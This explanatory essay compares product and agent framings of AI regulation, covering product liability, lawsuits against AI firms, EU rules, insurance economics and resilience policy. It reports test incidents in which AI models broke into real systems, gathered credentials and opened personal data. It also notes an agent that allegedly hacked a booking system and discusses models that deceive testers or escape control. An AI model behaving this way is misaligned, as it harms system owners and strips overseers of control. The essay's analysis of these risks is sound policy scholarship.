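# AI as a product or an autonomous agent: the policy regimes each framing implies

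## What does it mean to treat AI as a product or as an agent?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, executive orders, export rules and voluntary agreements with the companies that build it. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Much of the disagreement over what such rules should do stems from disagreement over what AI is. Some people see it as a product that firms make and sell, and they want those firms to be held responsible for it. Others see it as an agent that acts on its own and could one day escape its makers' control, and they want governments to intervene much earlier.

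### One model, described twice

Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones of its time. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a price of $8 per million tokens (short chunks of text) that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. Customers can buy access from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They use the model for coding, financial analysis and scientific work. Safeguards divert many questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files to sell shares to the American public, gives the company's industry code as 7372, for prepackaged software.

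A regulator who reads all this will ask, as with any product, whether it does what the seller claims and whether the company tested it with reasonable care. If a bank relies on a faulty analysis and its clients lose money, the regulator will also ask who pays, whether Anthropic, the bank, or whoever built the tool in between.

Anthropic describes its technology rather differently in the risk factors, which make up about a third of the same share filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the company's warning that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic also warns that misaligned models, which act against the intent of their developer or user, could end up working outside its controls. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports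 the company's disclosure that four of its models got into other people's real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information.

That description raises other questions for the regulator. Can anyone stop the model halfway through a task? Would the company's tests expose a model that hides what it is doing? Who else could get hold of the model, and should anyone have trained it?

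The warnings concern Anthropic's models as a group, and they appear in a risk section, where a company lists whatever might hurt its investors, so they don't show how likely the harms are. In the four break-ins, Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the tasks it had set them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks instead that the document plays the danger down in an attempt to sound like a normal company. Still, the product page and the warnings do not contradict each other, because both describe the autonomy that customers pay for. The product page advertises that Fable 5.2 can work on a vague engineering problem for days while directing more than a thousand subordinate AI processes.

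### The two framings

In the product framing, AI is a technology that people make, sell and control, so duties fall on its makers, its users and its deployers (businesses that use a model in their own services). In the agent framing, AI is itself an actor, in either of two senses. An AI system may be an economic actor that transacts or carries out tasks for someone, so the law must decide who is responsible for its acts. In the second sense, called the successor framing, AI may become a superhuman actor that escapes human control or replaces humans as the dominant power.

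A shopping assistant that orders the wrong boiler creates a real problem for contract law, but it doesn't threaten human survival. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) traces the legal problem to the link between control and responsibility, which regulators normally take for granted and which a system can break by deciding and acting without a person.

The word "agent" does not by itself determine whether an AI system should be treated as a product. Engineers use "AI agent" for software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A chatbot displays code for a user to copy, while the coding agent described in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) edits the project files, tests the result and improves it. Such software is hard to fit under rules that assume, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) puts the problem, a static artifact whose effects always pass through a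 human user. Even so, one can still regard the coding agent as a product. The European Union's AI Act does not define "agent". According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), its drafters chose a functional definition of "AI system" so that they would not have to rewrite it each time designs changed.

### Normal technology and superintelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for the product framing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They describe today's AI as a tool, and predict that people and organisations will keep control of it for the foreseeable future and that its large economic effects will take decades to arrive. They therefore argue that governments should treat AI as they have treated other powerful general-purpose technologies. They count electricity as a normal technology too, so by "normal" they do not mean minor.

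Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends mostly on the claim that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and much less when they develop it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later restatement, describes a long causal chain between a more capable model and any effect on society. Companies have to turn the model into applications, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to change around them. Each stage gives people a chance to intervene, so the speed of progress in the laboratory matters less than it seems to. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the point with a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it, so a system that takes orders so literally would never get to make consequential decisions.

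People who hold the superintelligence view are not reassured by the robot example. Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, and a system near that level might know it was being tested. It could behave well on small errands and turn harmful only once it had enough power to get away with it, so its good record would be weak evidence that it was safe. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that models already show some deception, but they call it an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help and access to the model's internals.

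The two camps also disagree about which step toward disaster to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps. First, rising capability gives AI systems power over their surroundings. Then that power leads to loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Narayanan and Kapoor would prevent the first step by restricting what systems can reach and do. Their opponents doubt that anyone can keep an arbitrarily capable system from gaining power, so they focus on the second step and try to ensure that even a very powerful system would not act against human interests.

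On the superintelligence view, the danger can build up before there is any product. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He considers the risk from current models low, but he worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build ever more capable successors. A failure at the end of that process might be irreversible, because the people who would have to correct it would no longer be in charge.

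Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic now tells investors AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" because its models contribute to its own research. That is a forecast, but the four break-ins have already happened. They occurred during testing, which counts against any strict version of the claim that harm arises only after deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor qualified their claim with "primarily", and they could fairly reply that a laboratory has deployed a model once it gives the model access to live systems, even if nobody has bought it. But if deployment includes a company's use of its own model, a rule that takes effect at the point of sale comes too late to cover that use.

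Self-improvement is a harder test. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor judge that the AI community is nowhere close to it. That judgement looks weaker now that Anthropic reports that its models write a large share of its code and increasingly perform its research, and Mowshowitz reads self-improvement as the company's core business plan. But their main argument doesn't depend on that judgement. They hold that the important limits on AI's power lie outside the system, in access, institutions and physical experiments, and that technical redesign cannot remove them. The dispute is largely about whether they are right.

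### From framing to policy

Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that the framing matters because audits, standards and courts can catch up with AI if it follows the path of electricity, but may stop working if AI marks a rupture. Makrehchi thinks AI is on both paths at once. Few advocates explain how they get from the framing to a policy, but the reasoning generally runs through four steps: where the harm arises, who can prevent it, whether anyone can repair it afterwards, and therefore when the state should act.

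Curl and Rozenshtein discuss a model that produces plausible but wrong medical information. The harm arises when somebody relies on the answer. The developer could have prevented it by training a more cautious model, the deployer by adding warnings, the platform by labelling the text, and the user by checking. Lawyers try to place liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, and in this case reasonable people will disagree about who that is. After the harm, a court can award damages and the developer can correct the model before more patients ask. The state can therefore rely on rules that apply after harm, which lawyers call *ex post*, and learn from each case.

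If a model escapes control while its developer is still using it for research in the laboratory, users and deployers cannot prevent the harm because they do not have the model yet. Only the developer, its suppliers of computing power and the government can. Afterwards, there may be no one able to pay for the damage. Anthropic warns that even a catastrophe well short of extinction might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. The state should therefore act before harm occurs, or *ex ante*, for example through compulsory testing or through licensing, under which nobody may build or release a model without official permission.

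Curl and Rozenshtein agree that prevention is worth more when harm is hard to reverse. They add that prevention requires officials to predict the harm, which is difficult with a technology that has so many uses, and that the resulting rules may forbid too much. The line between acting before harm and acting after it is also blurry, because the threat of having to pay damages makes companies careful before any harm occurs.

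The framing determines policy less than people on either side tend to suggest. Medical devices are products, yet the US Food and Drug Administration supervises them, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite this with approval as a check on how fast risky AI spreads. Treating AI as a product therefore does not commit anyone to waiting until people are harmed. Narayanan and Kapoor also put more trust in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, than in lawsuits. Treating AI as an economic actor mostly implies relying on the courts, because money can usually make up for a bad purchase or a broken contract. Only the successor framing gives a strong reason to act before harm occurs, and that reason enters at the third step, with the claim that failure may be irreversible.

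That claim also changes what counts as a safe model. Anthropic described an earlier system, Mythos Preview, as both its best-aligned model to date and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* examines this combination. Both descriptions can be true because expected harm is the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it does, and a more capable model can fail less often while doing far more damage when it fails. An inspector who counts defects would therefore pass a model that someone concerned with the worst possible failure might reject.

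### How to classify a rule

Politicians often describe AI in one way and regulate it in another, so it helps to sort rules by four markers.

The official rationale is the harm that lawmakers give as their reason for regulating. The thing regulated may be a use, a service, a model or the chips that run it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic built Fable 5 on the same foundation as its more restricted Mythos 5, with added filters that block risky outputs. A rule about products would treat them as two things, while a rule about models would treat them as one. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, raise a further difficulty because a developer cannot recall the parameters after publishing them.

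The trigger is what makes the rule apply. It may be an event, such as a sale or an injury, or a quantity, such as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁷ seconds (about 116 days) perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 10⁷ = 10²⁶ operations in total. A company can calculate this total before training begins, which makes it a convenient trigger for rules that apply before harm occurs. Finally, the remedy is what the state or the victim can obtain once the rule applies.

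The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US federal law, is a simple test case. Among other things, it requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated images.

| Marker | Typical of the product framing | Typical of the successor framing | The Act's removal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rationale | Harm from people's use of AI or from faulty systems | Loss of control | Abuse of the person in the image |
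| Thing regulated | A use, a sale or a service | A model, its parameters or the chips behind it | Platforms that host the image |
| Trigger | A sale, a complaint or an injury | Training compute or a dangerous capability | A notification to the platform |
| Remedy | Compensation, correction or removal | Refused permission, restricted access or a halt | Removal of the image |

The duty falls under the product framing on every row. It also applies to ordinary photographs made without AI. If Congress had instead required a licence to train an image generator, it could have kept the same rationale, but the other three markers would have moved to the successor column.

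## How does the product framing lead to liability and sector rules?

If AI is a product, the law already has rules for what happens when it injures someone. American courts developed product liability, the law that makes sellers pay for injuries from defective goods, largely in response to new technology. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, begins with the car, which led judges to let drivers and pedestrians sue a manufacturer they had no contract with. Judges later introduced strict liability for mass-produced goods, which makes defendants pay for harm they caused even if they weren't careless. She thinks AI is the next technology in this sequence.

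### What an injured person has to prove

Product liability applies only to products, which courts traditionally understood as tangible things. They judged services such as medicine or accountancy by whether the provider had been careless. Information doesn't fit neatly into either category. In one case Sharkey discusses, people became seriously ill after using an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms. They lost their claim against the publisher because the court regarded the book's contents as ideas. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. Someone has since ended up in hospital because an AI system misidentified a poisonous mushroom, and Sharkey doubts that courts should classify such a system by whether its output is more like the book or the chart. She would ask whether a company mass-produces it and exposes many people to its risks. By that test, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT is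 a product, while an AI agent trained on one law firm's files to imitate its style looks more like a service.

Some plaintiffs prefer to call AI a service. In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, which began in March 2026, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by helping someone litigate without a lawyer. The law firm Epstein Becker Green expects courts to classify AI feature by feature, and advises clients to treat it as both a product and a service for now.

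The next question is whether the product was defective. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, such as a hairline crack that makes one bottle of Coca-Cola explode, and the maker is strictly liable for it. A design defect is in the blueprint, so every unit has it. To decide whether a design is defective, most courts weigh its risks against its benefits, and some require the plaintiff to describe a safer alternative that would keep the benefits. In a failure-to-warn claim, the court asks whether the maker gave reasonable notice of dangers that were not obvious.

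AI fits this scheme unevenly. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the copy that gave it is usually identical to every other copy, and the fault lies in the training. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, therefore expects courts to treat most harmful outputs as design defects. That would bring "strict" product liability close to negligence, because courts would ask whether the company could reasonably have made a safer product. Herbosch would count poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers liable for the resulting harm however careful they had been. But the law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks judges who see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers.

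Unlike strict liability, negligence depends on the cost of precautions. Under the Learned Hand test, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented (B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the reduction in the probability of harm and L the size of the loss). Suppose a precaution would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $200 million accident, which makes it worth $2 million. A company that refuses to spend $1 million on it is negligent. If the precaution costs $3 million, the company can skip it and owe the victims nothing. Under strict liability, the company would have to compensate the victims in both cases.

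The plaintiff also has to prove that the defect or carelessness caused the injury, which is hard when even well-built systems make some mistakes. Herbosch borrows a solution from medical malpractice law. If proper treatment would have given a patient a 30 per cent chance of avoiding an injury worth $1 million, a court can award $300,000 for the lost chance, and it could compensate a person injured by AI in the same way. A plaintiff doesn't always need to look inside the model to prove fault. Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that a court could infer fault just from an autonomous car running a red light.

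Several companies may have contributed to a product, which raises the question of who pays for the harm. A component supplier can be liable for a defective part, so a model's developer can be liable even if another company built the app. Sharkey argues that a developer may also have to act on what others foreseeably do with its product, for instance once it learns that users are retraining its image generator on child abuse material. She would place liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Herbosch thinks this is usually the developer, but would hold a doctor responsible for relying on a tool whose error rate the doctor knew.

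### What the courts have done

The best-known test of these ideas is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which users talk to chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that its app was a service and that the chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product liability claims go ahead in part. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, including the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about ideas the chatbots expressed. She declined, at that stage, to hold that the model's output was speech. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component supplier, based on the allegation that it had contributed technology to the app and helped integrate it.

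The judge considered whether Garcia's allegations, if true, would support a claim, and no jury tested them. In July 2025 the court refused the defendants an early appeal, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several like it, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeal court has therefore reviewed the judge's line between design and ideas in *Garcia*, and other judges are free to draw it elsewhere.

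A jury has since ruled on design choices in a neighbouring industry, social media. In March 2026 jurors in Los Angeles found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had been addicted to social media since childhood. They awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay because a federal law, Section 230, shields platforms from responsibility for what their users post. Epstein Becker Green call this product liability logic applied to an algorithm, which describes the argument fairly, but the jury found negligence. The judge denied a new trial in June and both companies have appealed, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). By late September the parties in the next round of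 Californian trials were disputing evidence, as Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reported.

State governments have obtained much more. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that in August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and change its platforms in a settlement with 48 states. In New Mexico, which had already won its own case, a judge ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 and restrictions on AI chatbots, terms that are hard to distinguish from regulation.

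Attorneys general have now turned to OpenAI. Florida sued on 1 June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) asserts that ChatGPT is a product under the state's strict liability law. The state argues that ChatGPT is more dangerous than ordinary consumers would expect, that its risks outweigh its benefits and that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design. Other counts allege failure to warn, negligence, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance. The state lists human extinction among the design's dangers, citing OpenAI's own warnings. It thus uses a fear typical of the successor framing as evidence of a design defect. It is hard to see how a court could act on that danger, since no one could sue after an extinction, and the state turns immediately to deaths that have already occurred.

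Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the complaints share long identical passages and mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming that its products were safe. The states are suing under their consumer protection laws (Associated Press, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026). A deception claim lets a state avoid much of the argument over whether a chatbot is a product. The states also complain of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes against their users' intentions, and Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. None of the nine state cases has reached trial.

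Private plaintiffs rely more heavily on product liability. The National Law Review reports that plaintiffs in a group of consolidated California cases allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without testing how its tendency to flatter users would affect their mental health. OpenAI may respond much as it has in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

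### What legislators have done

Congress could settle the classification question by statute. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act to do this in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defective design, missing warnings and broken promises about what a system does. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

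The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which is separate from the AI Act and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Victims must prove that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove carelessness. Courts may consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A maker that still controls the software through updates cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared later. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity.

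For AI, the rules on proof may matter more than the definition. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the company then has to rebut the presumption. But a company can escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, and developers of opaque models will surely try this defence. The directive also covers only death, injury, and damage to property or personal data, so a bank that loses money on a faulty analysis cannot claim under it.

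### Sector regulators and utility rules

Sector regulators can act before a product is sold, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medical devices. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The FDA sorts devices by risk. To get approval for a high-risk device such as a pacemaker, the maker must provide evidence that the device is safe and effective. Makers of most moderate-risk devices must show that theirs is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, while most low-risk devices need no review. Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries, and the FDA can order recalls. The maker of an AI device can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, so that it doesn't have to apply again each time it retrains the model.

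Sharkey wants AI to face both premarket review and lawsuits, because each supplies information that the other lacks. Before a drug goes on sale, the FDA sees only trial data. New dangers emerge when a larger and more varied population takes the drug, and the threat of lawsuits gives the manufacturer a reason to look for and report them. The FDA can then tighten its requirements. Until legislators write such rules for AI, Sharkey would rely on liability.

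Her model works better for drugs than for the riskiest devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a device blocks most claims under state law that the device was unsafe. An AI company with official approval would hope for the same protection, so a legislature that wants both approval and liability should say so in the statute. The FDA's reach also depends on a product's intended use. A company that sells software for reading scans needs to deal with the FDA, but the maker of a general chatbot may not, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

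Ramzanali (2025), in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, applies the product framing to market power. He divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argues that policymakers have neglected the cloud, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the market. These companies also design chips, build models and invest in other developers, and Ramzanali reports that cloud companies already favour the firms they have invested in over startups. He compares them to the American railroads, which by his account held 90 per cent of the coal market at the start of the 20th century, until states and then Congress passed laws against discriminatory pricing. For the cloud, he proposes rules on interoperability and equal treatment of customers and, if necessary, the forced separation of businesses. These rules would not help someone injured by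 a defective model.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a 0.3 per cent risk of causing a $500 billion disaster, and a $600 million precaution would cut the risk to 0.1 per cent. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss by 0.002 × $500 billion, or $1 billion, so it is worth buying. But the developer can lose at most $50 billion. Even under strict liability, the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only 0.002 × $50 billion, or $100 million, so it would not spend the $600 million.

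Negligence law doesn't fix the problem. A developer that skips the precaution fails the Learned Hand test, because the precaution costs $600 million and would prevent $1 billion in expected harm. Taking it would free the developer from liability, but avoiding liability is worth only 0.003 × $50 billion, or $150 million, to the developer, which is less than the precaution costs.

Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance could give it a financial reason to take precautions, provided the insurer checks those precautions and bases the premium on them.

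| Who bears the loss | Amount they can lose | Value of the precaution to them | Worth $600 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | $50 billion | $100 million | No |
| The developer, after $10 billion of insurance | $60 billion | $120 million | No |
| The developer, after $250 billion of insurance | $300 billion | $600 million | Break-even |
| An insurer covering everything | $500 billion | $1 billion | Yes |

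With full coverage, a fair premium would be $1.5 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it, so the developer would save $1 billion in premiums by spending $600 million on the precaution. But no private insurer is likely to write a policy for $250 billion, let alone $500 billion. A smaller compulsory policy would pay the victims of ordinary accidents and give insurers a reason to inspect developers, but in this example it would not lead the developer to buy the precaution. Some legal scholars propose that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse, so that a company pays for the risk while it still has the money.

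The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. Congress also capped their total liability, so the public still bears any losses above the cap. Operators also need a licence before they can run a reactor. If AI could cause harm on that scale, even someone who sees it purely as a product has a reason to want rules that apply before the harm occurs.

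### Leicht's objection

In *AI Is Not A Product*, the policy writer Anton Leicht accepts that current AI systems are products and that AI is in many ways a normal technology, but he thinks product regulation is the wrong model. One of his complaints is that it leaves no room for trade-offs. A company cannot avoid paying a victim by showing that its system has helped many other people. Yet the knowledge that makes a model a good tutor may also make it useful to a criminal, and a developer cannot easily remove one use and keep the other. Leicht expects each interest group to see only the harm in its own field and demand a rule against it, until the rules stifle the technology.

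This is right about damages and narrow statutes, but it overstates the case against design-defect law. In a design-defect case, a court does weigh a product's benefits against its risks, and the plaintiff may well lose if no safer design would preserve the benefits. But neither a court nor the FDA is in a position to weigh better schooling against a greater risk of bioterrorism.

Leicht also argues that autonomy breaks the link between an injury and the people behind the system. Some agents will act for many users at once, or on instructions so vague that nobody clearly chose the result. Axios reports a minor example from Australia, where a user asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer. Leicht adds, following the writer Dean Ball, that strict liability for acts a developer can neither predict nor prevent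 might paralyse deployment.

Herbosch thinks existing law can handle most of this, as it has handled earlier technologies. Developers choose the training data and safeguards, so they can still reduce foreseeable harm and spread the cost through their prices. The law usually requires them to foresee only the general kind of injury, not exactly how it will happen, and unauthorised access to a computer is now a familiar kind. Whether the user should answer for the agent, as an employer does for an employee, is a question for agency law. Herbosch limits his argument to present-day agents, though, and concedes that rapid progress may require more fundamental reform, with more attention to the agent's own behaviour. He wrote that in December 2025, and companies are now giving agents more access to accounts and other live systems.

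Leicht uses smartphones as his example of systemic harm. He argues that if phones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, the damage came from their cumulative spread, and stricter product regulation would have done nothing about it. The Meta cases weaken this example, because a jury found fault with the design of particular platforms and a judge ordered changes. But they support Leicht on timing, since the plaintiff in Los Angeles was 20 when the jury ruled on an addiction she said began in childhood.

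His most damaging point is that rules triggered by a release miss models a developer uses only internally. They may also fail to restrain a developer that feels forced by a race to release an unsafe model and accepts the consequences. A negligence claim doesn't require a sale, so the owners of the systems that Anthropic's models broke into during testing could at least try one. But if an internal failure did more damage than the developer could pay for, its victims would face the same problem as those of the $500 billion disaster.

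Leicht would aim policy at the inputs to AI, including the companies that build frontier models, the distribution of computing power and research on controlling AI systems. He admits that this means tolerating some scams, job losses and crimes that governments could have prevented. He thinks governments have to choose because political capital for AI rules is limited. That is a good argument against passing dozens of new product statutes. It is weaker against lawsuits, since Garcia and the attorneys general sued under existing laws.

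## Why does the product framing favour resilience over restriction?

Lawsuits and product approval deal mainly with products that go wrong. They do less about a criminal who uses a properly working model to break into a hospital's computers, especially if the criminal lives abroad and has no money. A government worried about such misuse can restrict the model, or it can help the hospital keep intruders out and recover quickly from break-ins. People who see AI as a product mostly prefer helping the hospital.

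### Four approaches to new technology

In *Resilience*, the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017) describe four ways to govern a new technology, sorted by whether they take effect before or after harm and whether they are permissive or prohibitive.

| Approach | Takes effect | Attitude to the technology | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Permissive | A new chemical |
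| Precaution | Before harm | Prohibitive | Genetic modification of a flu virus |
| Liability | After harm | Prohibitive | An accident with a self-driving car |
| Resilience | After harm | Permissive | Artificial intelligence |

In risk analysis, officials estimate how likely and how serious a harm is, then reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This works for an ordinary chemical, which laboratories can test on cells and animals. When data are missing, officials have to make assumptions, which can greatly change the estimate. Estimates of the danger from dioxins and furans, two groups of toxic pollutants, have differed 1,600-fold on the same experimental evidence.

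Precaution requires people who want to go ahead with a technology to show first that it is safe. Marchant and Stevens recommend it for experiments that make bird flu more contagious, because an escaped virus could do catastrophic and irreversible damage. They think it is a poor guide for most technologies. Its supporters rarely say how much evidence should trigger a restriction or lift one, and they tend to ignore the benefits that people lose while they wait.

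Liability avoids speculation because courts deal with harm that has already happened, but it depends on proof. Someone who developed lung disease decades after inhaling carbon nanotubes would struggle even to identify the manufacturer.

An electricity network is resilient if few homes lose power in a storm and the company reconnects them quickly. Resilience depends on measures prepared in advance, most of which help only after something has failed. Some are procedures, such as monitoring a product after its release or making a regulation expire unless officials renew it. Others are more tangible, such as stockpiles, backup systems and switches that shut a machine down.

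In 2017, Marchant and Stevens assigned AI to resilience because they considered the risks of superintelligence "diffuse and distant", which was a judgement about timing. They also accept that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely harm is serious and irreversible. Anyone as worried about extinction as Anthropic's Evan Hubinger could therefore use their scheme to place AI under precaution, alongside the flu virus. They did not want to rely on resilience alone. A summary from the ASU College of Law, where both taught, describes it as a way to rely less on risk analysis and precaution without giving them up.

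### Why Narayanan and Kapoor choose the fourth

Narayanan and Kapoor use this scheme in *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They think approaches that act before harm are poorly suited to AI, because nobody can tell in advance what people will do with a general-purpose system. They consider liability a better fit, but causes are hard to prove and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful products. They also broaden resilience slightly, to include making harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a model's parameters, as well as limiting damage.

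Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case concerns what a government may reasonably do when experts disagree. They argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither past cases to calculate from, as a car insurer does, nor known rules, as a poker player does. They want policies that still help if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They also object to restricting people's freedom because of a forecast that others can reasonably reject, which a licensing law would do and funding for better defences would not. The objection has some force, but a decision not to restrict also relies on a contested forecast, and the people who would suffer if it were wrong have not agreed to it either.

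Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on practical grounds, that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, because the evidence of fraud is elsewhere, in the list of targets and the fake website. Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the email. They therefore want the main defences placed where attackers try to use the model's output.

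Narayanan and Kapoor divide resilience measures into four groups. One protects society in general, for example by supporting a free press. Another helps governments respond, for example by hiring more technical experts. A third provides more direct defences, such as early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. They hope that people can accept these three whatever they expect of AI.

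The remaining group, the contentious one, includes open-weight releases, wide access to powerful AI for defenders, and oversight by several regulators instead of one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such measures might make a superintelligence harder to control, but they would still pursue them cautiously while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Changing course is possible with regulators, which a legislature can merge or abolish, but not with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so any caution about open weights has to come before the release.

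### Where each defence acts

Many serious cyberattacks exploit a flaw in software. To fix it, someone has to find the flaw, the developer has to write a patch, and users have to install it. Automated tools have long outperformed people at finding flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes, while symbolic execution analyses the code to find inputs that would make it misbehave. Criminals can download these tools too, but in a May 2026 essay, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders gained more from them, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. They see language models as continuing this trend. They concede that earlier transitions were painful, and recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

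Bug bounties, payments to outsiders who report flaws, help at the same stage. But a hospital or a small public agency mostly runs software written by others, and may have hardly any security staff. Narayanan and Kapoor want such places to get AI-assisted red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to expose its weaknesses, and want bounties to cover more than technology companies' products.

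Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar approach to biological weapons. A terrorist needs information, materials, specialised equipment and practical skill learned in a laboratory. They accept that AI may make the information easier to get, so they would put obstacles at the later steps. Companies sell synthetic DNA made to order, and a supplier can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens before agreeing to make it. Governments can also track who obtains dangerous materials, and can ask trusted experts to try to get past these controls with AI's help. These measures would work equally well against a terrorist who had never used AI. The argument would weaken if models became good enough to teach the practical skill as well.

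| Domain | Step | Defence at that step | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Software contains an unknown flaw | Automated bug-finding, bounties | Developers and outside researchers |
| Cybersecurity | The developer learns of the flaw | A patch | Developers |
| Cybersecurity | A patch exists but users have not installed it | Faster installation, help for small organisations | Hospitals, agencies, governments |
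| Cybersecurity | An intruder gets in | Limited access rights, backups | Whoever runs the network |
| Biosecurity | Someone orders synthetic DNA | Screening of the sequence | DNA suppliers |
| Biosecurity | Someone seeks other materials | Tracking and access controls | Suppliers and governments |
| Biosecurity | A disease begins to spread | Early warning, pandemic preparation | Health authorities |

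### The exchange with Derek Thompson

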